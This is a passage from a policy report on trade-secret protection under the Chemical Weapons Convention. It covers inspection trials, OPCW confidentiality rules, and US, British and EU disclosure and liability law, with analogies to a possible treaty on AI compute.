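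Ranges prevent this calculation. If an operator declares only that the plant made between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, neither a competitor nor the secretariat can work out the yield. An operator making 8,000 tonnes could report the correct range and divert several thousand tonnes without the declaration showing it. The treaty accepts this loss of precision for chemicals that industry makes in very large amounts and that are generally further from a weapon. It requires more detail about Schedule 2 chemicals, many of which would be easier to convert into weapons.

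Inspectors can recover some of the detail missing from a declaration at the plant, where they may examine production records and compare the raw materials consumed with the product made and shipped. The Office of Technology Assessment thought access to these records arguably created the greatest risk to proprietary data. But the company can choose which documents to produce, watch who reads them and keep the originals, whereas it would lose control of any precise figures it submitted in a declaration.

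Some firms could also keep their records for treaty chemicals separate from their other records. This requires a substantial initial investment but makes later reports easier to prepare. A suspicious inspector could still ask to see all the records, to check that the firm had not moved incriminating transactions into the other set.

### The trial at Luling

Governments tested the draft inspection rules in practice inspections at their own sites. A study by EER Systems Corporation for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency analysed more than 40 of these trials, at both military and civilian sites. The third American trial, at a Monsanto agricultural chemicals plant in Luling, Louisiana, included a direct test of industrial espionage. The United States reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament in August 1991, in document CD/1100.

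Monsanto placed one of its own chemical engineers on the inspection team and asked him to collect as much useful proprietary information as he could. He did not know how the Luling plant operated. By examining the equipment and records, he learned enough about the production process to save a potential competitor significant development time and money.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case. The engineer had no regular inspection duties, could concentrate on spying for two and a half days, and worked under less supervision than the rest of the team. The plant's escorts would find a real inspector easier to watch.

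In other respects the test may have understated the risk to the plant. A routine inspection of a Schedule 2 site can last 96 hours, which is longer than the engineer had, and inspectors can return in the same year. An industrial-security expert told the Office of Technology Assessment that a real spy would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. The Monsanto engineer first had to work out how the plant functioned. The trial took place at a single site, and the congressional study does not quantify the competitor's saving, so the trial shows that useful espionage is possible but not how much a typical inspection would reveal.

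In another American trial, the host company installed a locked container at the site to protect sensitive drawings and documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential plant drawings or descriptions of operating procedures.

### How much inspections add to the risk

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the treaty's reports and inspections would probably add only slightly to the espionage chemical companies already faced. To steal a particular secret, a competitor would need a willing inspector on the team that visited the right plant. The inspector would have to know what to look for and find it within the agreed limits of the inspection. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing a current or former employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

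Chemical companies were already losing information in other ways. In a 1992 survey by a committee of the American Society for Industrial Security, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal proprietary information. They described 21 incidents and gave costs for six of them, totaling $86.25 million, an average of about $14 million each. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the incidents, and foreign firms or governments in 35%.

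These figures probably exaggerate how common the problem was. The committee sent its questionnaire to 5,000 companies across many industries and received only 246 replies, about 5%, and victims of espionage had more reason than others to respond. The figures still support the narrower point that a competitor had several ways to obtain a secret before any treaty inspector arrived.

The comparison with bribery is most convincing for a planned theft by a company or government. It is less convincing for an inspector who happens to see something valuable and later sells it to a former employer. Inspectors might also reveal secrets by accident when they discuss their work with one another. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised both dangers. It also noted that the people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant would often come from the industry, and would know which secrets were valuable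 and who might buy them. Some analysts wanted to bar inspectors from working in private industry for at least five years after they left the inspectorate. Others preferred to train new recruits from the beginning, so that their first loyalty would be to the international organisation.

An increase that is marginal for the whole industry could still ruin one company. Some small chemical firms depend on their expertise in a single type of reaction, and a specialist might learn something valuable from seeing the layout of their equipment. A large company with many products can usually survive the loss of one process. The finding was also a forecast, because the treaty's inspectors had not yet visited any plants.

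### Military secrets in the negotiations

American negotiators often spoke of the need to protect trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment says in a footnote that protecting national-security information was a much greater problem in the talks. The main difficulty was the challenge inspection, which a member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, if it suspects a violation. Such an inspection could therefore take international inspectors to military bases and intelligence facilities.

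Challenge inspections were less of a threat to most chemical companies. A government would be unlikely to request one at a declared plant that inspectors could visit routinely, unless suspicions persisted after those visits. Defence contractors were in a harder position because some used treaty chemicals and also held military secrets. They had to weigh a small chance of a challenge inspection against the high cost of preparing for one.

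It is therefore hard to tell how much business contributed to the treaty's limits on inspectors' access. In the dispute over the June 1991 proposal, companies asked for wider inspections, while the US government narrowed them to protect military sites. Governments negotiating over AI data centres may likewise cite private developers' trade secrets when their main concern is their own military or intelligence work.

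### The Senate debate of 1997

The Chemical Manufacturers Association continued to support the treaty when the US Senate considered it for approval. The US Business and Industrial Council and some smaller firms opposed it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records an April 1997 hearing at which the chairman, Jesse Helms, called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and said the session was meant to discuss its destructive effects on American business. The witnesses included Kevin Kearns, the council's president, and executives from Spears Manufacturing and Dixie Chemical.

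Large and small companies had reasons to see the treaty differently. One major manufacturer with about 50,000 employees already had some 1,700 people spending most of their time on reports to federal and state agencies. For such a company, the treaty meant a few more forms. Carpenter had described the extra cost as "incremental" and ultimately "acceptable".

A firm that made chemicals to order typically had fewer than 100 employees and often could not predict its production for the coming year. If a new order changed its declared plans, the firm might have to report the change five days before production began. It would also have fewer people to escort inspectors or check documents for trade secrets.

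Smaller firms had also played little part in shaping the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that most of them and their trade associations had lacked the time or money to follow the Geneva talks. Many did not know that the treaty would apply to them. When the US arms control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties that year, only 110 took part. The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented most of the country's production capacity but only a minority of the companies that would have to report.

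By the time the Senate voted, enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect without the United States. It was due to enter into force about six months after the 65th ratification. If the United States had stayed out, the treaty would have barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American firms after three years, and members might later have extended the ban to Schedule 3. The American chemical industry had net exports of about $16 billion in 1992, so this gave it a strong commercial reason to support joining, even if it worried about inspectors.

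The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about industrial espionage, since they were also deciding whether to ban a class of weapons and whether to join a treaty that would take effect regardless. Concern about trade secrets continued after the vote. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2003), a briefing for Congress, still listed the loss of proprietary information among the treaty's effects on American industry. After ratification, Congress also had to decide how federal agencies would protect the data they collected, and it did so in an implementing law in 1998.

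## The confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW had confidentiality rules for its staff in The Hague before American lawmakers had decided how their own agencies should protect chemical firms' data. The convention's Confidentiality Annex took effect with the rest of the treaty in April 1997 and has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, as the American *Article-by-Article Analysis* points out. A month later the member states adopted a longer Policy on Confidentiality, which an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW had helped to draft. The current version, which the OPCW (2017) approved at its annual conference, contains most of the working procedures. The policy gives firms somewhat less security than the annex because the conference can amend the policy by its own decision.

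### What the annex requires

The OPCW must ask for as little information as possible and specify it as precisely as it can, which gives a national authority grounds to reject a vague request. But how much its secretariat needs depends on what it has to check. To find out whether a plant has diverted chemicals, for instance, it can justify asking for records that it wouldn't need just to confirm that the plant exists.

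The state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential. If the state has not decided, the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can treat the information as confidential when its disclosure could damage that state or the working of the convention. A firm cannot make this decision itself and must persuade its national authority to classify the information as confidential.

Inside the secretariat, access to confidential information depends on a person's job. Each post has a written description of the information it requires, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to read a file. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. A state can reject a proposed inspector, but the annex gives it no express right to block an analyst at headquarters. An analyst may read declarations from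 many competing firms, and could learn more by comparing them than an inspector learns at one plant.

The annex also requires the secretariat to store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. The policy does this with codes. A code limits the damage if someone loses a page or glances at a colleague's screen, but an expert may still recognise the plant if few others in the country make the same chemical on that scale. Codes would hide even less in frontier AI, where the size of a training run could reveal which of a handful of companies ran it.

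Photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for a particular plant may stay locked up there, much as sensitive design documents can under nuclear safeguards. These papers do not enter the OPCW's classification system, but inspectors must protect them as if they had its highest classification.

Paragraph 7 of the annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave, and sets no end date. Paragraph 9 also requires each of them to sign a secrecy agreement, which in the standard form published by the OPCW (2015) covers their employment and the following five years.

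After the signed agreement expires, the inspector must still keep the information confidential, but the duty becomes harder to enforce. The policy suggests reviewing the agreement for possible use in legal action, and without it a court may have only the treaty and its own national law to apply. Five years is short for a catalyst that a firm has used for decades, though it may be long enough for many AI training methods. Neither paragraph stops a former inspector from working for a competitor.

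### Levels of sensitivity and rules for release

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, using the tests of damage and selective advantage. The table shows the levels, with examples from the policy.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the interests of a state, a firm or a citizen, or the convention's credibility | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
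| Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports, facility agreements |
| Highly Protected | Would cause them serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers with the quantities each one bought |

The policy lists declarations as examples at all three levels because the state chooses each declaration's level. The criteria for the levels mention only damage, although the policy also calls the recipient's advantage an essential factor. This could be a problem for a firm that could not show a loss even though a competitor would gain from its secret.

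A state can avoid the problem by choosing a higher classification level, which the secretariat may not lower without the state's written consent. National authorities therefore have little reason to choose a low level. The secretariat does most of the extra work, since it must authorise access to Highly Protected information in writing, case by case, and normally needs a second, senior official to approve each copy. These restrictions last indefinitely unless the state has set an expiry date.

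A high confidentiality level requires the secretariat and the recipients of a declaration to handle their copies with more care, but it does not reduce the number of governments entitled to receive the declaration.

The policy uses "dissemination" for passing information to staff and member governments, and "release" for passing it to anyone else. It allows public release only of general information, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state that consents. In the confidentiality supplement to its declarations handbook, the OPCW (2008) assures national authorities that the secretariat strictly controls even unclassified material.

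Confidential information can also go to an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, on conditions that keep it from the public. If the state concerned does not request or agree to this, the conference or the Executive Council, a smaller governing body, decides. The Director-General must separately seek the state's written consent, but the state may not withhold it to avoid its obligations. The policy does not specify who judges whether a state is refusing for that reason. A state under suspicion could therefore have its firms' data sent to the Security Council over its objection.

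### One plant's declaration

Suppose a British plant made 8,000 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, last year and declares its output as a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The national authority marks the form as Protected and includes it in Britain's annual declaration. Every member must submit a declaration each year, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports the status of submissions as of 31 March 2026.

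Under the 2008 procedure, an accredited British representative would make an appointment and carry the document to a particular room at headquarters. Two staff members would check the representative's identity card, and the secretariat would sign for the delivery. The OPCW asked states not to use email, ordinary post, couriers or fax for classified information, and could not guarantee that papers sent that way stayed secret in transit.

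The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) explains that sending documents by diplomatic pouch can cause delays, which may hold up the evaluation of declarations and the planning of inspections. The secretariat set out an electronic alternative in 2014, and a later note by the OPCW (2026) calls it a "critical communication mechanism". An electronic system avoids these delays, but an intruder who broke into it might obtain many files at once.

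Once the declaration arrives, staff register it, check its classification and store it under the plant's code. The system logs who opens the file and when. If an analyst uses the declaration in a report, the report must be classified at least as highly as its most sensitive source. The policy also states that a combination of data can be more sensitive than any of its parts, as SRI had found in American firms' domestic filings.

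The plant made more than 200 tonnes, so it is open to inspection. According to UK government guidance for firms (2016), inspectors come essentially to verify the declaration and confirm that the site's activities are consistent with the convention. The OPCW allows the host state to point out equipment, documents and areas that the state considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must consider any proposal for protecting these, and may not record unrelated information they happen to see.

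These precautions also cover physical traces. Dust on a sleeve could reveal something about a process, so inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind. An outside laboratory that receives a sample must sign a secrecy agreement and later destroy or return the sample.

The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the secretariat removes sensitive detail where necessary before sending the report to anyone but the inspected state. If Britain and the inspectors disagree about whether a fact is relevant, Britain is entitled to full consultation, but it cannot keep the fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant. Otherwise a cheating state could suppress evidence by calling it a trade secret. A real trade secret can therefore enter the report if it bears on compliance.

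### What other governments receive

Under paragraph 2(b) of the annex, member states routinely receive each other's initial and annual declarations. The policy treats every member as having an "unquestionable need to know" this information. The secretariat needs no further approval to hand over the data, and the state that supplied them cannot prevent it. The need-to-know rule therefore restricts the organisation's own employees much more than it restricts foreign governments.

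The text is somewhat unclear about how much of the phosgene declaration this covers. Under the convention's detailed rules for Schedule 3 plants, any government that asks is entitled to a list of declared sites, including their names, main activities and chemicals, but not their production ranges. If those rules set the limit, a rival would learn that the British plant makes phosgene, but not how much. However, paragraph 2(b) refers to the declarations themselves, "in accordance with" the detailed rules. That phrase could limit what the secretariat passes on, or merely describe how states must prepare their declarations.

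A government that receives the data may use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the convention. It should protect them at least as well as its own comparable secrets. But each additional copy increases the chance of a leak. If 100 governments held a declaration and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be almost 10%.

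The IAEA made the opposite choice, as the table shows.

| Recipient | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear model agreement of 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own government | Collects the data and passes them on | Collects the data and passes them on |
| International staff | Those whose work requires it | Those with safeguards duties |
| Other member states | Entitled to each other's declarations, with some doubt about the detail | No routine access |
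| Governing body | May receive confidential information that it needs | The Board may see specific information to the extent necessary |
| Public | General information, or more with the state's consent | Summaries about nuclear material, if the states concerned agree |

The Convention's system increases the risk of a leak to a rival state, because the rival receives declarations without having to spy. It also makes a leak to a rival firm more likely, since officials in many countries can pass a copy to a company at home. The risk of public release rises too, because keeping the information secret may depend on the disclosure laws of every country that holds it.

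The nuclear system avoids most of these extra copies. But because it leaves a rival government no lawful way to get the same information, that government has more reason to recruit an inspector or break into the agency's files. A successful theft would also give it information that other governments did not already have.

Neither system does much to stop a firm's own government from using the data for another purpose. The chemical treaty limits how a state uses data it receives from the OPCW, but the firm's government has the data before the OPCW does.

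The chemical system's wide distribution of declarations has compensating benefits. A government with good intelligence might notice that a plant it knows about is missing from a neighbour's declaration, while the secretariat might have no reason to suspect the omission. Wide distribution also makes it harder for the secretariat to ignore an inconsistency for political reasons.

States already declare national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals separately from individual plants, according to the industrial section of the OPCW's declarations handbook (2008). As a middle course, an AI treaty could similarly have states share national totals of compute with each other and give the details of each training run only to the secretariat. Other governments could then check the totals against their own estimates, but would be less able to spot a missing run.

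### Investigating a breach

The Director-General must investigate if a state alleges a breach or if the facts give reasonable grounds to suspect one. The policy counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whatever the motive or result. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation. This helps the victim, because an investigator can establish that someone broke the handling rules without proving that a competitor received the secret.

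A firm still depends on its government. The Director-General is obliged to act without independent grounds only when a state makes the allegation, and the investigators consult company representatives whom a state has nominated. A small firm may struggle to interest its national authority in a complaint, particularly one that would upset relations with another country.

The Director-General is also investigating the organisation that he or she runs. To limit this conflict of interest, the policy requires that the Executive Council be notified once there is enough evidence for a case affecting a state's interests. If the investigation is still open after three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report. The investigation has no fixed deadline, but a state dissatisfied with the final report can take the matter to a separate commission.

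Serving employees face the most serious consequences from this process. The Director-General can suspend them or cut off their access during the investigation, and must discipline those found responsible. The only penalties for former employees are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. These would hardly deter someone who has already collected the money and taken a well-paid job with a competitor.

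### Immunity and prosecution

Criminal punishment requires several further decisions. OPCW staff have immunity from legal proceedings, and former staff may keep it for what they did while employed. The Director-General can waive immunity only for a serious breach, after establishing who was responsible and that damage resulted, and the person may be able to appeal. Damage is hard to establish when a trade secret leaks, because the firm may not know who has the secret or how much business it has lost as a result.

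After a waiver, a prosecution still requires a member state to bring proceedings. The policy calls for a state to do so, but leaves each state to decide whether its law applies. Suppose an inspector from one country learned a secret at a plant in a second, sold it to a company in a third and then retired to a fourth. The country where the plant stands has the strongest reason to prosecute, but the suspect is elsewhere. The other three may have no law against the act, or may not want to embarrass one of their own citizens or companies.

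If the suspect lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can ask the governing bodies for permission to approach that country's government, which has no duty under the treaty to help. Even a willing prosecutor might have to explain the secret in court to prove that the inspector sold it, so a firm could reasonably prefer no trial.

The policy allows the conference to consider a common arrangement for serious breaches by staff, but it does not create one or prescribe the national laws that states should adopt. Staff therefore face a real threat of prosecution only where a state has a suitable law, can reach the suspect and is willing to prosecute.

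### The Confidentiality Commission

The commission for confidentiality disputes has 20 seats, four for each of the OPCW's five regions. Its members serve in a personal capacity for no more than three consecutive two-year terms. The OPCW looks for backgrounds in fields such as the chemical industry, data security and law. The 2023 to 2025 membership included citizens of Russia, Ukraine, Iran, China and Britain. Members may not hold another post in the organisation or have financial ties to it, so they are more independent of the secretariat than the Director-General's own investigators.

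The commission can hear a dispute over a breach that involves both a state and the organisation. It can also hear a case that the conference refers to it or that two states agree to bring. A company cannot bring a case itself. The commission first tries mediation, and if that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations.

Two states can get a binding decision if they agree to arbitration when they bring their dispute. The rules do not offer this option to a state in dispute with the organisation, which is the kind of dispute that would matter to a firm if an inspector had leaked its secret. The commission is nonetheless a standing body that meets annually (Melono 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*), so a victim's government would not have to negotiate a new tribunal after a leak. A critical report by members from several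 regions could still embarrass the organisation into changing its procedures.

The enforcement rules are weakest where a government is responsible for the leak, even though paragraph 2(b) gives the declarations to member governments. The Director-General can ask a government how it handled the data, including who received them, and can take the matter to the Executive Council. But the government supplies its own account, and the policy prescribes no specific penalty. If the investigation finds that a breach involves only the interests and actions of member states, the Director-General's specified duty is to inform the states concerned.

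### Who pays for a leak

Under paragraph 22 of the annex, the OPCW itself "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A practical argument for this rule is that member states, including the victim's own, fund the OPCW and would have to cover any damages. A claim over one valuable secret could also be large enough to disrupt inspections.

The disadvantage is that the body hiring, training and supervising the inspectors owes no compensation when one of them sells a secret. Its incentive to be careful is mostly indirect. States that distrusted it could mark more data as Highly Protected and make inspections harder. That pressure may work well after a scandal but do little for the firm whose secret was sold.

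Paragraph 22 does not protect the inspector or a competitor that bought the secret. The firm could sue either, but it would face the usual problems of proof and jurisdiction and, in the inspector's case, any immunity. An inspector is also unlikely to be able to pay for the loss of a major industrial process. The policy leaves compensation to national law or separate agreements, so firms in two countries could suffer the same leak and only one might recover anything.

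## Disclosure law and liability for treaty data since 1998

The Confidentiality Annex restricts the OPCW's staff and the governments that receive its files, but it does not settle what a national authority must do when a journalist or competitor asks for a form that a domestic firm has just submitted. Many countries have freedom-of-information laws that give the public a right to official records, and a treaty's secrecy clause helps officials refuse a request only if domestic law gives that clause effect. British courts, for example, cannot apply such a clause until Parliament enacts it. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, warned that firms could lose valuable information if domestic disclosure laws did not adequately protect it.

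American chemical companies were worried about the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that the industry was particularly troubled that foreigners had the same rights under the Act as citizens. Some analysts alleged that foreign corporations systematically filed requests through American law and consulting firms to learn competitors' secrets. Agencies could refuse a request if releasing the information was likely to harm the competitive position of the firm that had supplied it. But the harmless-looking figures that SRI had warned about might not qualify for this exemption.

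The industry wanted an exemption for everything that companies themselves considered confidential. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a possible model, a 1988 law on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. That law required the Attorney General to limit the disclosure of companies' reports as far as feasible. It also let a company sue whoever disclosed its information, unless that person worked for the Drug Enforcement Administration, which collected the reports.

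### The exemption for chemical declarations

Congress created a separate exemption (now 22 U.S.C. § 6744) in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998. Officials may not release confidential business information in response to a FOIA request if the government acquired it under the Act or the treaty. A current or former official who knowingly and wilfully discloses such information without authority faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to the OPCW's staff, although the Director-General would first have to waive their immunity.

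The exemption does not stop the government from giving the information to the secretariat, other states parties, congressional committees and federal agencies that enforce other laws. The committees may not pass it on unless the law requires or authorises them to, but this restriction is hard to enforce against members of Congress because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say there. The government must also produce the information in legal proceedings where it is relevant, keeping it confidential only as far as it can without impairing the case.

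The broadest exception, for disclosure in the national interest, can cover a whole category of information. Congress did not define the national interest, and a 1999 executive order gives the decision to the State Department, in coordination with other departments. The department must normally notify the firm and wait 30 days. A firm that objects gets a hearing and must learn the decision at least 10 days before the release. Because the agency proposing the release conducts the hearing, the firm may have only those 10 days to ask a court to intervene.

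### What the firm has to mark

The Act defines confidential business information as trade secrets or commercial or financial information that is "privileged and confidential". Its examples include chemical structures and any result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a firm makes. The first version of the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* turns this definition into 13 categories, which extend to safety records and a log of the vehicles entering a site.

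The department decides in advance which boxes on its forms are confidential, so a firm does not have to mark them. If the firm wants to protect anything else, such as details in an attachment, it must identify that information in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would probably cause competitive harm. This saves work for a small company with no lawyer, but only for information that officials expected to be sensitive when they designed the form.

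The Act does not protect some information. For example, a firm that gives advance notice of importing or exporting a Schedule 1 chemical has to rely instead on export-control rules or the general exemptions in FOIA. The department's policy is to mark all plant information in its declarations to the OPCW as at least Protected.

### What general American law would protect

Without the 1998 Act, a chemical firm would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The classification rules cover information that foreign governments supply in confidence, so the exemption suits a declaration from another country. It applies less well to an American company's own declaration, because officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and may not classify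 it to restrain competition.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that from 1974 a leading appeals court decision required an agency that withheld information to show that release would either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or cause substantial harm to the firm's competitive position. In 1992 the same court relaxed the rule for information that firms supplied voluntarily. The change did not help firms that were legally required to report, as they would be under a treaty.

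In June 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. It first relied partly on a statute protecting certain food-stamp data, but an appeals court held that the statute did not cover the amounts. It then relied on Exemption 4 and lost again, because the trial judge considered the predicted harm speculative.

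A grocers' trade group took the case to the Supreme Court and won. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The court did not decide whether a firm always needs that assurance. The Department of Justice advises agencies to consider it anyway, and accepts that a long practice of protecting similar records can imply one. A new AI treaty would have no such practice, so a developer would want a written promise before submitting its first declaration. If the agency told developers that it would publish the information, Exemption 4 would not protect it.

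An agency may have to consider harm even when the information is confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) quotes a policy that committed the Department of Justice to defending a refusal only if the agency reasonably foresaw harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibited disclosure. Congress added a similar test to FOIA in 2016. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that, under Exemption 4, the relevant harm is to the commercial or financial interests of the firm that supplied the information. That ruling restores part of the burden that the Supreme Court had removed.

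An agency can also release information that Exemption 4 allows it to withhold. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA's exemptions permit secrecy but do not require it, and that FOIA gives a firm no right to block a release. According to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, a firm can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, usually by arguing that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business data without authorisation. The firm must justify keeping the information secret. The court normally reviews the agency's existing record, so a firm that gave the agency only a brief objection may not be able to add evidence later.

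### Why firms prefer a dedicated statute

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 3* explains that the other statute must leave officials no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information to be withheld. The 1998 Act fits the last description better than the first, because it names types of business information but lets the government release them in the national interest.

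A dedicated statute is safer for firms because the agency only has to show that the information is of a type the statute protects. The foreseeable-harm test of 2016 does not apply to Exemption 3. Officials cannot release the data at their own discretion, and under the 1998 Act would have to use the national-interest procedure. The maximum prison sentence is also longer, at five years compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act.

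The protection depends on careful drafting, as the food-stamp case showed. A statute that protected "model architecture", for instance, might leave a list of training data exposed. According to the Department of Justice, a statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify for it. If Congress omitted the citation from a new AI law, developers might have to rely on Exemption 4, even if the law clearly promised secrecy.

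### Claims for stolen secrets

Because the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, Congress also had to decide whether American firms should bear the loss. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had set out several alternatives, including an international compensation fund, an industry-run insurance scheme, and claims against the US government. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that the government must pay compensation if it takes a trade secret, but the government could argue that an inspector who stole one was not acting on its behalf. It could also invoke sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent.

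Section 6713 of the U.S. Code treats acts that OPCW staff carry out under the treaty as acts of the United States, and it bars the government from invoking immunity. Firms can seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims for a lost secret, and they can sue in the district courts for damages caused by wrongful acts.

A firm claiming compensation must notify the State Department a year before filing, and the department uses that year to seek redress through diplomacy or other means. In court, the firm must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support its claim if nobody rebuts it. It has to show that an act or omission by an OPCW official or inspector caused its information to be disclosed or taken without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim.

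Suppose inspectors visit an American firm's plant that uses a secret catalyst, and 18 months later a foreign competitor begins selling the same product at a lower price. The firm suspects an inspector but cannot prove who disclosed the process, so it would probably lose an ordinary lawsuit. Section 6713 requires the court to consider whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. If the timing and other evidence make a prima facie case, the government must show that the competitor did not get the process from the inspectors, and the competitor has little reason to help it.

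Congress set an easier test for firms than the Office of Technology Assessment had proposed. The office wanted firms to prove their claims on the balance of evidence, and warned that an easy test would make the government pay for secrets that firms had lost in other ways. If an AI treaty used Congress's test, the government could face claims over methods that competing laboratories had found independently.

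The compensation rule covers the actions of OPCW and American officials, but does not mention officials of another member state who leak a declaration they received lawfully. A firm could argue that American officials caused the loss by sending the declaration abroad, but a court might not accept this because the treaty requires those officials to send it.

### Sanctions on those who took them

The Act makes it US policy to recover any compensation the government pays. If an inspector acted at the direction of their own government and that government refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it. American firms can also sue a foreign company that acquired or used the stolen property.

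Once a court has held the United States liable, the Act imposes sanctions on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped disclose the secret. For at least 10 years, they cannot buy American arms or export-controlled technology, or borrow from American banks. If a foreign government knowingly helped, it loses arms sales and most American aid for at least five years, unless the president waives the sanctions for national security reasons. Full compensation can end either set of sanctions early. The Act also bars leakers and people who trade in the stolen information from entering the United States, along with their spouses and minor children.

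The severity of these sanctions depends on how much the target needs from the United States. Losing military aid would be a serious penalty for an American ally that relied on it. The United States has barred arms sales to China since 1989, so that part of the law would add little in a treaty between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Sanctions on a Chinese company that used the secret might be more effective, especially if it depended on American chips or software.

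The U.S. Code also requires the president's reports to Congress to describe possible industrial espionage during inspections and identify anyone who claims to have lost a trade secret. The reports help Congress judge whether the protections work. They may also discourage a firm from claiming a loss if it does not want investors to know about it.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain restricted the disclosure of confidential business information in section 32 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, before it had a general freedom-of-information law. According to Tanzman and Kellman, officials may disclose this information without consent in order to carry out the convention or the Act, for criminal investigations and proceedings, to enforce import and export restrictions, in an emergency that endangers the public, or to help the International Court of Justice settle a dispute. Unlawful disclosure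 carries up to two years in prison.

The British list has no general national-interest exception and does not let every regulator use the data to enforce any law. Germany limits other uses more directly, by requiring authorities to use the information only for the purpose for which they received it. South Africa's maximum prison sentence for a breach of confidentiality is 10 years.

The table compares how general disclosure law treats the main grounds for secrecy. The EU column covers Regulation 1049/2001, which applies to documents held by EU institutions.

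| Reason for secrecy | United States | Britain (Freedom of Information Act 2000) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| International relations | Exemption 1, if officials have properly classified the information | Section 27, unless the public interest favours release | Article 4(1), with no weighing of the public interest |
| Commercial secrets | Exemption 4, subject to the foreseeable-harm test | Section 43, unless the public interest favours release | Article 4(2), unless an overriding public interest requires release |
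| A secrecy rule in another law | Exemption 3 | Section 44, with no weighing of the public interest | No general exemption, but a special law can affect how the courts apply Article 4 |

Under section 44, the 1996 Act's prohibition on disclosing chemical declarations applies even if disclosure would benefit the public. Section 43 instead requires officials to weigh the arguments in each case, and the Information Commissioner or a tribunal can disagree with them.

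Under the EU rules, an institution must consult a firm that supplied a document before releasing it, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. A member state can ask the institution not to release a document that the state supplied, but the Court of Justice held in 2007 that the state must base its objection on one of the regulation's exceptions.

### The case for openness

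An AI treaty would depend on a government's assurance that it had collected accurate declarations from its companies. If the public could see neither the declarations nor the checks on them, it would have to trust that assurance. An agency could protect a favoured company by accepting an implausible figure from it. Outside researchers might notice that the figure did not fit the size of the company's data centre, but only if they could see the figure.

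Justice Stephen Breyer made a more general version of this argument in the *Argus Leader* case. He agreed that the old harm test went too far, but would have allowed information to be withheld only if its release would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he wrote, a law meant to reveal dealings between government and business could become unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". Two other justices joined his opinion.

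The majority replied that Congress had sought a workable balance, and that the government may need to offer secrecy to get firms' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the decision could make some firms more willing to supply information. This argument is weaker for treaty declarations, which companies have to submit. But a company still chooses how much to explain beyond the legal minimum, and a developer that fears publication may answer an ambiguous question as narrowly as it can.

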